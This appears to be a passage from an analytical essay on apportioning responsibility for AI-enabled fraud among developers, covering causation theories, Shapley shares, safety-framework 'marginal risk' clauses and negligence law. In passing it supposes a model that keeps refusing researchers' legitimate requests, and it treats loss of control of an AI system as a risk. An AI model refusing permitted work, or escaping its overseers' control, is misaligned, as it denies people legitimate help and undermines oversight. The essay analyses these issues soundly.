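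Parfit's approach explains how B and C can be responsible for something, but one difficulty is whether it makes merely taking part count morally. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* describes Eggleston's objection that this would be inconsistent with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares of the credit or blame. The paper answers that an act can be wrong as part of a harmful set even if mere participation has no moral weight.

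The group as a whole might also have been replaceable. Suppose developer D had an equivalent model in reserve and would have released it in month 12 if nobody else had released one. If A, B and C had all held back, they would then have prevented only 1,200 incidents. The excuse that someone else would have done it therefore applies to the group too, and an analyst has to estimate a replacement lag for all three developers together.

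The smallest-group test can also include a party whose act had no effect. Suppose nobody misused C's model. C would still belong to the group from month 10 on, because misusers would have used C's model if A and B had not released theirs. To exclude C, the analyst needs a test of what actually happened in each incident.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Under the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set," a condition contributed to a harm if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that condition. The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the underlying idea in 1959. Richard Wright developed it into a general test of causation, which *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) sets out in full.

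Wright applies the test to a 1904 New York case, *Warren v. Parkhurst*, in which 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek. The stench made a property downstream useless, although no mill discharged enough to do this alone. Suppose it took 15 discharges. No mill was a but-for cause, because the other 25 would still have made the property useless. But any mill and 14 others were together sufficient, and those 14 would not have been sufficient without it, so every mill contributed under the test.

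The test also distinguishes duplicate causes from pre-empted ones. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough, both are causes. If the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives, only the first is a cause, because a sufficient set for the second would have to include a house that was still standing when it arrived.

Whether A, B and C are like merged fires or like a first and second fire depends on which effect is being explained. Suppose a fraudster used B's model in month 20 to write the email that cost a pensioner her savings. B's release is part of a sufficient set for that fraud. The releases by A and C are not, because the fraudster never used their models, so they resemble a fire that arrived too late. (If B trained its model on A's outputs, A's release could also be part of the set.) But if the effect is that criminals had access to the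 capability in month 20, all three releases contributed to it, as merged fires would.

Wright and Puppe (2016) reject a popular way to rescue the but-for test by describing the harm in more detail. A lawyer might describe the pensioner's loss as "a fraud committed with an email written by B's model." B's release then becomes a but-for cause, since nobody could have committed that exact fraud without it. Wright and Puppe point out that the same trick could make anything a cause. Adding the victim's hat to the description of an injury would make the hat a cause of it. The legally relevant fact is that the pensioner lost her savings, and she could have lost them to an email from another model.

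Fumerton and Kress (2001) criticize the NESS test in *Causation and the Law*, although they call Wright's work the most successful and influential in its area and report that most scholars consider it an improvement on Hart and Honoré. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, argues that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient." If Claire poisons Pamela's tea, it is unclear whether the poisoning is sufficient for Pamela's death, or whether the set must also include the facts that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote. This problem is worse for AI, because publishing a model does not guarantee that any fraud will occur, and a convincing email fools only some of its readers.

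Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, worries that tests based on sets of causes let courts find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The mill owners are an example, yet many people would still think they should pay something. But the worry is reasonable for a developer whose model played a trivial part, because NESS gives only a yes or a no, and so treats a mill that discharged one bucket the same as one that discharged a thousand.

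### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causation using variables and equations. Let *a*, *b* and *c* each equal 1 if that developer has released its model and 0 if it hasn't, and let *h* equal 1 if criminals have the capability. Then:

h = max(a, b, c)

In month 20, changing *a* from 1 to 0 leaves *h* at 1, so A's release is not a but-for cause. But Halpern and Pearl allow the analyst to change other variables first. If *b* and *c* were both 0, *h* would depend on *a*, so A's release is a cause. The same goes for B's and C's. (Further conditions stop this method from making everything a cause.)

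Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces this yes-or-no answer with a number. If an analyst has to change at least *k* other things before the outcome depends on a given act, the act's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). In an election won 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

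A's degree of responsibility for an incident is therefore 1 in month 2, 1/2 in month 6 and 1/3 in month 20. Multiplying by the number of incidents in each period gives A 400 + 300 + 867, or 1,567. B gets 300 + 867, or 1,167, and C gets 867. These happen to add up to the total of 3,600, but degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to the whole, and in the 6–5 election they add up to 6.

The formula is also partly a convention. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^*k* might sometimes match intuition better. Using 1/2^*k* would give each developer a quarter of the incidents from month 10 on. The shares would total 2,950, leaving 650 incidents unassigned.

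Some evidence suggests that people reason in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of players counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted people's judgments of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test did. Halpern notes later evidence that people also consider how many ways an act could have become decisive. These findings about what people find natural are useful for designing a rule that the public has to accept, but they don't show that the rule is right.

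Adding detail to the equations can change who counts as a cause. In Chockler and Halpern's main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If the equations record only who threw, both are causes. If they also record whose rock hit, Billy is not a cause. Similarly, all three developers are causes of the pensioner's loss in month 20 if the equations record only who had released a model, but only B is a cause if they record which model the fraudster used. Halpern considers this dependence on the equations an advantage because it makes people argue openly about which description of the events is better.

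Researchers have also revised the definition several times, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal versions of actual causation. Under the stricter version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the three releases together are the one cause of the capability being available in month 20, and each release is only part of that cause. Every but-for cause is still a cause under all three main Halpern–Pearl versions, so A's responsibility for the first 400 incidents does not depend on which of them is used.

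Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, defining a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected given what they knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Developers are in a similar position if they release models at the same time without knowing which one a fraudster will choose.

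The degree of blame depends on whether "what they knew" includes what they should have found out. A developer that never tested its model for misuse might sincerely have seen no danger. Its degree of blame would then be zero based on its actual beliefs, but could be high based on the beliefs it would have had after testing. The measure also leaves out intentions and the available alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgment.

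### Three ways to divide 3,600 incidents

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a standard way to divide a joint result among several parties. Each party's share is the average amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. These orders are only part of the calculation and are unrelated to the actual launch dates.

The first step is to find the harm for each combination of developers. Any group that includes A causes 3,600 incidents. A group with B but not A causes 3,200, and C alone causes 2,600. The second step is to go through the six orders:

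| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3,600 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 3,600 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 400 | 3,200 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 400 | 3,200 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1,000 | 0 | 2,600 |
| C, B, A | 400 | 600 | 2,600 |
| **Average** | **1,567** | **1,167** | **867** |

The averages add up to 3,600 before rounding. A quicker way to get them is by assigning all of the first 400 incidents to A, dividing the next 600 equally between A and B, and dividing the last 2,600 equally among all three. This is why the results match the degrees of responsibility in this example.

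The calculation can also account for one release speeding up another. Suppose that B would have needed 9 months without A's model to copy, and that C was independent. B alone would then cause 2,700 incidents instead of 3,200. A's share rises to 1,817 and B's falls to 917, while C's does not change.

A simpler method is to divide the incidents by use. If culprits used A's model in 50% of them, B's in 30% and C's in 20%, the shares are 1,800, 1,080 and 720 incidents. An analyst who applies NESS to one incident at a time gets the same result. Some courts have used a related idea, market share, when victims could not identify which company had made a harmful drug.

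| Method | Question it answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for impact | How many incidents could this developer alone have prevented? | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | What did this release add on average, over all orders of joining? | 1,567 | 1,167 | 867 |
| Usage | In how many incidents did culprits use this developer's model? | 1,800 | 1,080 | 720 |

If a regulator fined developers according to any of these figures, they would try to lower them, and each method encourages different behavior.

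Dividing responsibility by but-for impact favors developers with close rivals. B and C are assigned none, so the safest strategy is to launch the day after someone else. A could also create its own rival by licensing the model to another firm, which publishes a version a week later. The observed lag would then be a week, and A's apparent impact would fall to about 23 incidents. An analyst can correct for this by treating the second release as a consequence of the first, but only if the license is public.

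Under the Shapley value, a developer that launches later receives a smaller share of responsibility because it shares in fewer incidents. Keeping misusers away from a model does not reduce its developer's share unless the analyst includes safeguards in the calculation, and C receives a share even if nobody misused its model. The method's main weakness is that the result depends on who counts as a party. If the analyst recognizes one more equivalent model from month 4, A's share falls from 1,567 to 1,250. A therefore has a reason to look for obscure models and argue that each could have been used to cause the same harm.

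Division by usage rewards developers for turning misusers away, which seems right, but it gives full credit even if the misusers switch to another model. Suppose A bans the people behind 700 of its incidents after month 4, and they all switch to B. A's share falls from 1,800 to 1,100, but the total is still 3,600. A developer can also reduce its recorded usage by deleting logs or publishing open weights. The companies that keep the best records would then be held responsible for harm done with other companies' models.

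### People who remove safeguards and people who misuse models

Parties other than the developers can also be causes. If every incident also required a company that removed a model's safeguards and a fraudster who used the modified model, and nobody would have replaced either of them, then both are but-for causes of all 3,600 incidents.

Adding the company and the fraudster to the Shapley calculation greatly reduces the developers' shares. In month 20 there are five parties, who can join in 120 orders. A developer makes the incident possible by joining only if the company and the fraudster have already joined and neither of the other developers has, which happens in 4 of the 120 orders. Each developer therefore gets 1/30 of the incident, and the three together get 10%. The company and the fraudster get 45% each. A's total for the 36 months falls from 1,567 to 270, B's from 1,167 to 137 and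 C's from 867 to 87.

The company and the fraudster get large shares because neither has a substitute in the example, not because of what they intended. The figures would be the same if both had been merely careless. If several companies had published stripped versions, each company's share would shrink and the developers' shares would grow. The analyst could also treat developers, removers and fraudsters as three groups and give each group a third. The developers would then divide 1,200 incidents among themselves instead of about 493.

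Legal theorists disagree about whether someone else's bad intent should reduce a developer's share of responsibility. Halpern recounts an example from Hart and Honoré in which Anne negligently spills gasoline. Her spill is a cause of the fire if Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into the gasoline, but the traditional legal view is that it is not a cause if he does so maliciously. Hart and Honoré similarly declined to apply their test when someone had only given another person an opportunity to act.

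Wright drops that restriction. In his view, the spill contributed to the fire whatever Bob was thinking, and Bob's malice matters only in deciding who should be held responsible for the fire. *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (Wright, 2021) separates what caused the harm, who is legally responsible, and who ultimately pays. This seems the better approach for AI, because it prevents a judgment about someone's character from changing the account of what happened.

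Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock offer a way to represent the traditional view by giving abnormal causes more weight than normal ones. But "normal" can mean common, morally acceptable or in line with convention, and misuse of AI can be normal in one sense but not another. Fraud is immoral, but at 100 incidents a month it is also predictable. A developer that expected the misuse cannot plausibly describe it as an unusual event that interrupted an otherwise harmless release.

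The fraudster's intent is a good reason to blame the fraudster more than the developer. But it does not by itself justify blaming the developer less than its own conduct deserves, because blaming one party more does not require blaming the other less. Compensation does have to be divided, because the pensioner should recover her savings only once. A rule could reasonably make the fraudster pay first, but the police may never find the fraudster, and the loss then falls on the pensioner or on another party, such as the developer.

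The company that removed the safeguards might be selling to criminals or helping researchers whose legitimate requests the model keeps refusing. Its intent affects how much blame it deserves, but the developer's responsibility is similar in both cases, because anyone who publishes open weights knows that someone is likely to remove the safeguards and should have considered that before releasing the model.

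### Choosing an action and assigning responsibility

A developer deciding what to do should use but-for impact, or its expected value if rivals' plans are uncertain. Carter retells a case of Parfit's in *Dilemmas* that shows why shares of credit can mislead. Four people can rescue 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. If I make up the fourth, my share of the credit is 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten people elsewhere. If I compared 25 with 10, I would stay, although 110 people would live if I left and only 100 if I stayed.

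A could make the same mistake. Suppose it can either withhold its model, which prevents 400 incidents, or release it and spend part of the revenue on bank security that prevents 800. If A credits withholding with its Shapley share of 1,567 incidents, withholding will look better, and choosing it would mean 400 more victims. Kagan rejects dividing harm equally for the same reason, because a share of the total has no particular connection to the results of one's own act.

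*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends ignoring a harm that others are certain to cause anyway, and argues that the fault in that case lies with the others. According to the essay, it is more troubling when everyone follows the same moral theory correctly and the result is still bad. The three developers could end up in that position. If each correctly predicts that the others will release, holding back would prevent no incidents for B or C and only 400 for A, so all 3,600 may follow without any developer miscalculating.

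But-for reasoning can deal with part of this problem if the developers consider more options. A could offer to withhold its model if B and C do the same. If there is a 20% chance that they accept and keep their word, the offer prevents 720 incidents on average, compared with 400 if A simply withholds its model alone. A also loses less if they refuse, because it can still release.

But-for impact is a poor guide for a regulator or court assigning responsibility afterward, because it assigns 3,200 incidents to no one. A rule based on it would also influence later releases. Suppose each developer expects to earn $10 million from a release and must pay $10,000 for every incident assigned to it. If all three release, A pays $4 million and the others pay nothing. Each developer therefore gains by releasing if it expects the others to, even though the three releases together cause $36 million in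 harm and earn $30 million.

Under the Shapley value, A would owe $15.7 million and B $11.7 million if all three released, so both would lose money. If A and B did not release, C would owe $26 million for releasing alone, so it would not release either. The Shapley value makes each developer take into account a harm that they can prevent only together.

The same rule can deter too much if it is introduced after the first release. Once A has published open weights, B's release adds no incidents, but B would still owe $11.7 million. B could then decide to withhold a useful model, which would prevent no incidents. A shared measure therefore works best if developers know about it before any of them releases a model.

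If reliable records show which models the culprits used, usage seems the fairer basis for compensation, because a developer whose model played no part pays nothing. The Shapley value is more useful when such records are missing, as they usually are for open-weight models, provided that someone other than the developers decides which models count as equivalent. Both figures measure a developer's causal role but not how careful the developer was.

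## Using competitors' models as the baseline before a release

Once A has published its model, B can correctly calculate that withholding its own would prevent no incidents. B could use the same calculation to justify launching with weaker safeguards than it had planned, since anyone its safeguards stopped could turn to A's model. Several real developers have written versions of this reasoning into their safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with published frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or by implication.

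Other industries rarely compare risks in this way. An aircraft company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art, which makes good existing systems the minimum standard. An AI developer that points to a rival's weak safeguards is using a bad system as the standard instead.

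### What the clauses allow

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

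These are the most detailed conditions any of the developers attached to lowering safeguards, but Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. One weakness is that requiring stronger safeguards than the other developer's sets no fixed minimum. If a rival's safeguards stop 10% of misuse, OpenAI could meet this condition by stopping 11%, and only its own judgment about overall risk would prevent it from going that low.

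Meta's February 2025 framework used a stricter definition of danger. A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model." Under this but-for test, if two companies are about to launch equivalent models on the same day, neither model reaches the threshold, however dangerous the capability. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

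In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the view that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole field applies them. It also kept the option of protecting a model's weights less strictly if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Unlike OpenAI, it attached no list of conditions. Microsoft and Amazon went less far and only measured how much a model adds to existing tools. Microsoft explicitly counted open-weight models among those tools.

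Anthropic's position has changed the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor racing toward a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, but it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This was an exception to its general promise, still in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), to keep the risk from its own models "below acceptable levels."

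Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and stopped promising to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

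Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it also has to report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve a risk report, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, have to approve it too.

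This is more disclosure and oversight than the other frameworks provide, but Anthropic itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. The trust's approval may also be a weaker check than it appears. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing to go public as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

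An appendix to the policy covers the opposite case, in which Anthropic is well ahead. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic therefore accepts an absolute standard when its replacement lag is long, but may apply a marginal one when the lag is short. This makes sense in terms of counterfactual impact, but developers keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence about them.

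It is unclear whether the appendix already applies. "Highly capable" means past the policy's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a November 10 filing that this threshold had been met, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

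### Have developers used these clauses?

No developer appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the 2025 clause is probably still in force. OpenAI would have to make a public statement to use it. In July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it wants to prepare for, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen."

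Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers both absolute and marginal risk, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but that doesn't mean Anthropic used the marginal figure to justify going ahead. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models covered were low. For that kind of risk, at least, Anthropic didn't need to argue that competitors' models posed it anyway.

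Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model described in its risk report.

Rivals' models can affect a release decision without leaving any record. A company that includes a comparison with them in its definition of danger, as Meta did, never has to announce an exception. If its model doesn't count as dangerous because a rival's is already available, the company's policy doesn't require the stricter safeguards.

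### Why developers want the option

Anthropic notes that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others keep training and releasing models with weak ones, the least careful developers "set the pace." The developer that paused may fall too far behind to do useful safety research or influence how the technology develops, which could leave the world less safe than it would have been without the pause.

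OpenAI's stated reason for using competitors' models as the baseline is that its own safeguards have a limited effect on overall risk if another company's unprotected model is already available. Williams and colleagues suspect that cost is another motive, although no framework mentions it. Safeguards take time and money, and a company may not want to pay for them if its competitors don't.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains more fully how a careful company could influence careless ones. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but acknowledges that leading also speeds up the whole field.

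The argument therefore combines a claim about safeguards with a claim about influence. The first concerns counterfactual impact and can be correct, as it is for B after A's release. The second is harder to check, but the example gives some idea of how large the influence would have to be. A prevents 400 incidents if it never releases. Suppose it releases instead, and its example persuades all three developers to adopt better safeguards from month 10, when 2,600 incidents are still to come. Releasing then leads to less harm than withholding only if the safeguards prevent more than 400 of those incidents, or about 15%. This calculation favors A because it assumes that the other developers would have adopted no better safeguards without its example.

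Nobody seems to have measured influence of this kind, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to overestimate it. Influence can also weaken safeguards, because rivals that copy a leading company's good practices may well copy its exceptions too. If they do, a company that lowers its own safeguards and assumes its rivals' will stay the same will underestimate how much harm it adds.

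### What a developer would have to establish

Williams and colleagues divide the reasoning behind these clauses into steps. A developer has to determine that a rival's model has passed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. None of the frameworks explains how a company would do this.

Companies can struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. According to Zinner, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speedup in the company's AI progress below the threshold of a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought the threshold might already have been crossed, although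 most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward "not yet." If specialists with access to a company's internal data can't settle such a question, a competitor without that access is unlikely to.

A company assessing a competitor's model would have to rely mostly on public tests and the competitor's own claims, which may be exaggerated. Overestimating the model is the dangerous error, because it makes the company's own safeguards look pointless. Open-weight models are easier to assess, since anyone can download and test them, so an open-weight release is probably the most likely to trigger one of these clauses.

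The developer then has to judge the rival's safeguards, and the dangerous error is to underestimate them. Companies keep some protections secret so people trying to misuse a model can't work around them. A tester can count how often a chatbot refuses a request, but might not see that the provider reviews suspicious accounts and closes them a day later. Two companies can also provide the same protection in different ways, so a missing filter does not prove a model is easier to misuse.

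Finally, the developer has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. OpenAI rules out a "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's earlier policy referred to a "small" one, but neither company gave a number. Even a fairly confident developer should be cautious about its overall conclusion. If it is 80% sure of each of the three steps, and the possible errors are independent, there is only a 51% chance that it is right about all of them. The true figure is probably lower, because commercial pressure gives the company a reason to be overconfident at every step.

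### When lowering safeguards adds to misuse

Even if the developer has judged its rival correctly, lowering its own safeguards leaves misuse unchanged only if misusers know the rival's model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

In the example, A's open-weight model is already causing 100 incidents a month when B prepares to launch a closed model in month 4. B has filters that would stop nearly all misuse, but is thinking of removing them because A has none. So far, the example has assumed that the number of incidents does not depend on how many suppliers there are. If that assumption is slightly wrong, the effects might look like this:

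| Why misuse rises when B removes its filters | Extra incidents a month |
|---|---|
| Some people know B's famous chatbot but have never heard that A's model could help them | 6 |
| Some know about A's model but can't get it running | 5 |
| Some succeed only by combining the two models, such as one that finds weaknesses in a bank's website and one that writes messages to its customers | 4 |
| **Total** | **15** |

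Over the remaining 32 months, removing the filters causes 480 additional incidents, a 15% increase over the 3,200 that would have happened anyway. B would be right that most misusers had an alternative, but its filters still made a difference. Announcing the change, as OpenAI's clause requires, could lead to more incidents by showing misusers which model has become easier to exploit.

The conditions are more likely to hold for protection against theft. If an equally capable model is available as a free download, hardly anyone has a reason to steal a closed one. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies make this comparison with open models when deciding how well to secure their weights. It is less clear whether the code allows the same reasoning for other safeguards.

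### Why accidents grow with the number of users

Accidental harm depends on how many people use a model with weak safeguards, even if similar models are already available, because nobody goes looking for it. Suppose a company with 10 million users removes its filter for dangerous health advice, and one user in a million is then seriously hurt each month, which is 10 injuries a month. A competitor with 200 million users then removes the same filter, reasoning that the risk already exists in the market. If its users are hurt at the same rate, the total rises from 10 to 210 injuries a month, even though the larger company only matched what the smaller one did.

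Williams and colleagues make a similar point about losing control of an AI system. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could roughly double that chance. The combined chance is 1.99% if the risks are independent. It would be lower if both models tended to fail in the same circumstances, and higher if each could make the other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. The first model's existence doesn't make the second one harmless in any of these cases.

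### How small increases accumulate

Comparisons with competitors could weaken safety standards suddenly or gradually. In the sudden case, one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and several others invoke their clauses that allow such comparisons at the same time to avoid falling behind. Outsiders would at least notice this. In the gradual case, small increases in risk build up from one baseline to the next.

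Suppose each release adds 5% to the risk left by the previous ones. If there were originally 100 incidents a month, there are 105 after the first release, 163 after the tenth and 208 after the fifteenth (100 × 1.05¹⁵). Each 5% increase is also larger than the last, rising from 5 incidents a month for the first release to about 10 for the fifteenth.

If each release raises the risk by 5% over the models already available, fifteen releases would roughly double it. New models have recently taken over the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index about every seven weeks, and at that pace fifteen releases would take about two years. If five companies each made three of those releases, every company could truthfully report that its own releases had raised the risk by only about 16%, although the total had doubled without anyone breaking a rule or making an error.

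### Ways to keep the total in view

A company or regulator can limit how much risk accumulates across releases by comparing each new model with a baseline from a fixed date, setting a ceiling on absolute risk, or requiring developers to publish both marginal and absolute risk. The table applies these rules to the fifteen releases, using limits chosen only for illustration.

| Rule | First release it stops | Incidents a month under the rule |
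|---|---|---|
| No release may add more than 10% to the latest baseline | None | 208 |
| No release may bring the total more than 25% above its level at the start | The 5th | 122 |
| The total may not exceed 150 incidents a month | The 9th | 148 |
| Developers must publish both measures | None | 208 |

#### A fixed-date baseline

Anthropic uses a fixed date to define one of its danger thresholds. A model meets the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's 2026 model doesn't affect whether Anthropic's model meets the threshold. Anthropic can still consider competitors' models when it decides whether to go ahead with a release.

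A fixed baseline date becomes harder to use as time passes. Testers would need to know how people would perform with only the AI of 2023, but most suitable volunteers have by now learned from newer models, and companies may have retired the old ones. The rule can also seem unfair, because the fifth developer in the table has to stop even though it adds no more risk than any of the first four. Developers who expect this have a reason to launch early, before others use up the allowance.

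#### A ceiling on absolute risk

A ceiling and a fixed-date baseline give different results once defenses change, even though a limit of 25% above 100 incidents a month starts out the same as a ceiling of 125. Suppose banks improve their security after the eighth release and halve all fraud, from 148 incidents a month to 74. A ceiling of 150 would then allow fourteen more releases. The fixed-date rule would still block the next one, because the better security would also have halved fraud in a world with only the old models, from 100 to 50, and 74 is still 48% above that. A ceiling is better for keeping harm tolerable, while a fixed date is better for tracking how much AI has added.

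The main difficulty with a ceiling is estimating the absolute risk. This may be possible for fraud, which the police can count. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Williams and colleagues note that comparisons between models can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities, which is one reason companies came to rely on marginal risk.

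#### Publishing both measures

Publishing both measures is the easiest remedy to adopt, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on a limit. After the fifteenth release, the developer would have to report that its model added 5% and that the total was 108% above where it started. The first figure is useful to a company deciding how to respond to its rivals, while the second is more useful to a government deciding whether to let the whole industry continue in the same way.

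The figures are of limited use if outsiders can't check them. METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much the company's AI progress had accelerated, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing some of the company's forecasts. Publishing the figures also can't stop a release by itself, and works only if customers, employees, investors or governments respond.

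#### Who has to follow the rule

Even when well designed, all of these rules do much less if they bind only one company. In the example, a ceiling that kept only B from releasing its model would prevent no incidents, while one that stopped all three developers from the start would prevent all 3,600. Anthropic gave essentially this reason for abandoning its own absolute commitment in 2026. It now recommends that third parties judge whether all relevant developers' safety arguments are adequate, preferably by similar standards across countries.

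## Proving causation in court

People harmed through AI can sue even where no rule limits what every developer may release. They usually sue in tort, the branch of law that lets a court order someone to pay for harm even if the two sides had no contract. The most widely used tort is negligence, or carelessness. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. The person suing must show that the claim is more than 50% likely to be true.

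### Five stages of the pensioner's claim

Suppose the pensioner who lost her savings to an AI-written email sues developer A. She must first show that A owed her a duty of care. Defendants seldom contest this, because American courts generally expect people to take reasonable care not to create risks of physical harm to others. But Choi notes that a defendant usually has no duty to stop someone else from doing harm, unless it had custody of that person or actively increased the danger. Some courts might also find that a developer owes no duty to distant victims it could not have foreseen. The pensioner never used A's model, so she would have to argue that publishing it increased the danger to people like her.

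Next, the pensioner has to prove a breach, meaning A did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done. Not knowing a commonly used safety technique is no excuse, according to Choi, and following industry practice isn't enough if the whole industry is careless. But courts would not expect A to have adopted the latest research. Breach may be the easiest stage for her if A expected 100 frauds a month and skipped an inexpensive safeguard, but she needs A's internal documents to show that, and she may never see them if the judge dismisses the case early.

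She then has to prove cause in fact, usually by showing that she would still have her savings but for A's breach. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system.

Proximate cause requires a sufficiently close and foreseeable link between breach and loss. A will argue that a hobbyist, an app builder and a fraudster all came between its release and the pensioner's loss. Choi thinks this argument is stronger when someone has retrained the model and it behaves very differently. Van der Merwe and colleagues say the modern trend is that a third party's misuse protects the defendant only if it was unforeseeable, and AI companies have publicly warned about misuse for years. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Behind the Curtain* that the companies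 that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves. But courts have sometimes protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, and they could do the same for AI developers.

Finally, the loss must be a kind that courts compensate. Negligence law mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, and Choi explains that courts often reject claims for purely financial losses, partly for fear of unlimited liability. The pensioner lost only money, so she could fail here even if she proved everything else. Losses such as declining trust in email from banks are even harder to compensate, because no particular person has suffered an injury that a court can value.

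The cost of suing is another obstacle. For a victim who lost $8,000, expert testimony about AI would probably cost more than she could recover. Victims can sometimes share costs in a class action, but judges often refuse to allow one if each member has to prove causation separately.

### Why every victim loses when the fraction is 23%

Suppose the pensioner gets past the other stages and relies on statistics to prove causation. AI caused 100 of the 433 monthly frauds, so the attributable fraction is 23%. If nothing distinguishes her case from the others, there is a 23% chance that AI caused the fraud against her. She needs more than 50%, so she loses. The other 432 victims have the same evidence and lose too, so developers pay nothing for the 100 frauds that AI caused.

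The same standard can also make developers pay too much. If AI had raised the monthly total from 333 to 700, the fraction would be 52%, and all 700 victims could win. Developers would then pay for 333 frauds that AI did not cause. Each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong, but when hundreds of cases rest on the same statistic, all the mistakes favor the same side.

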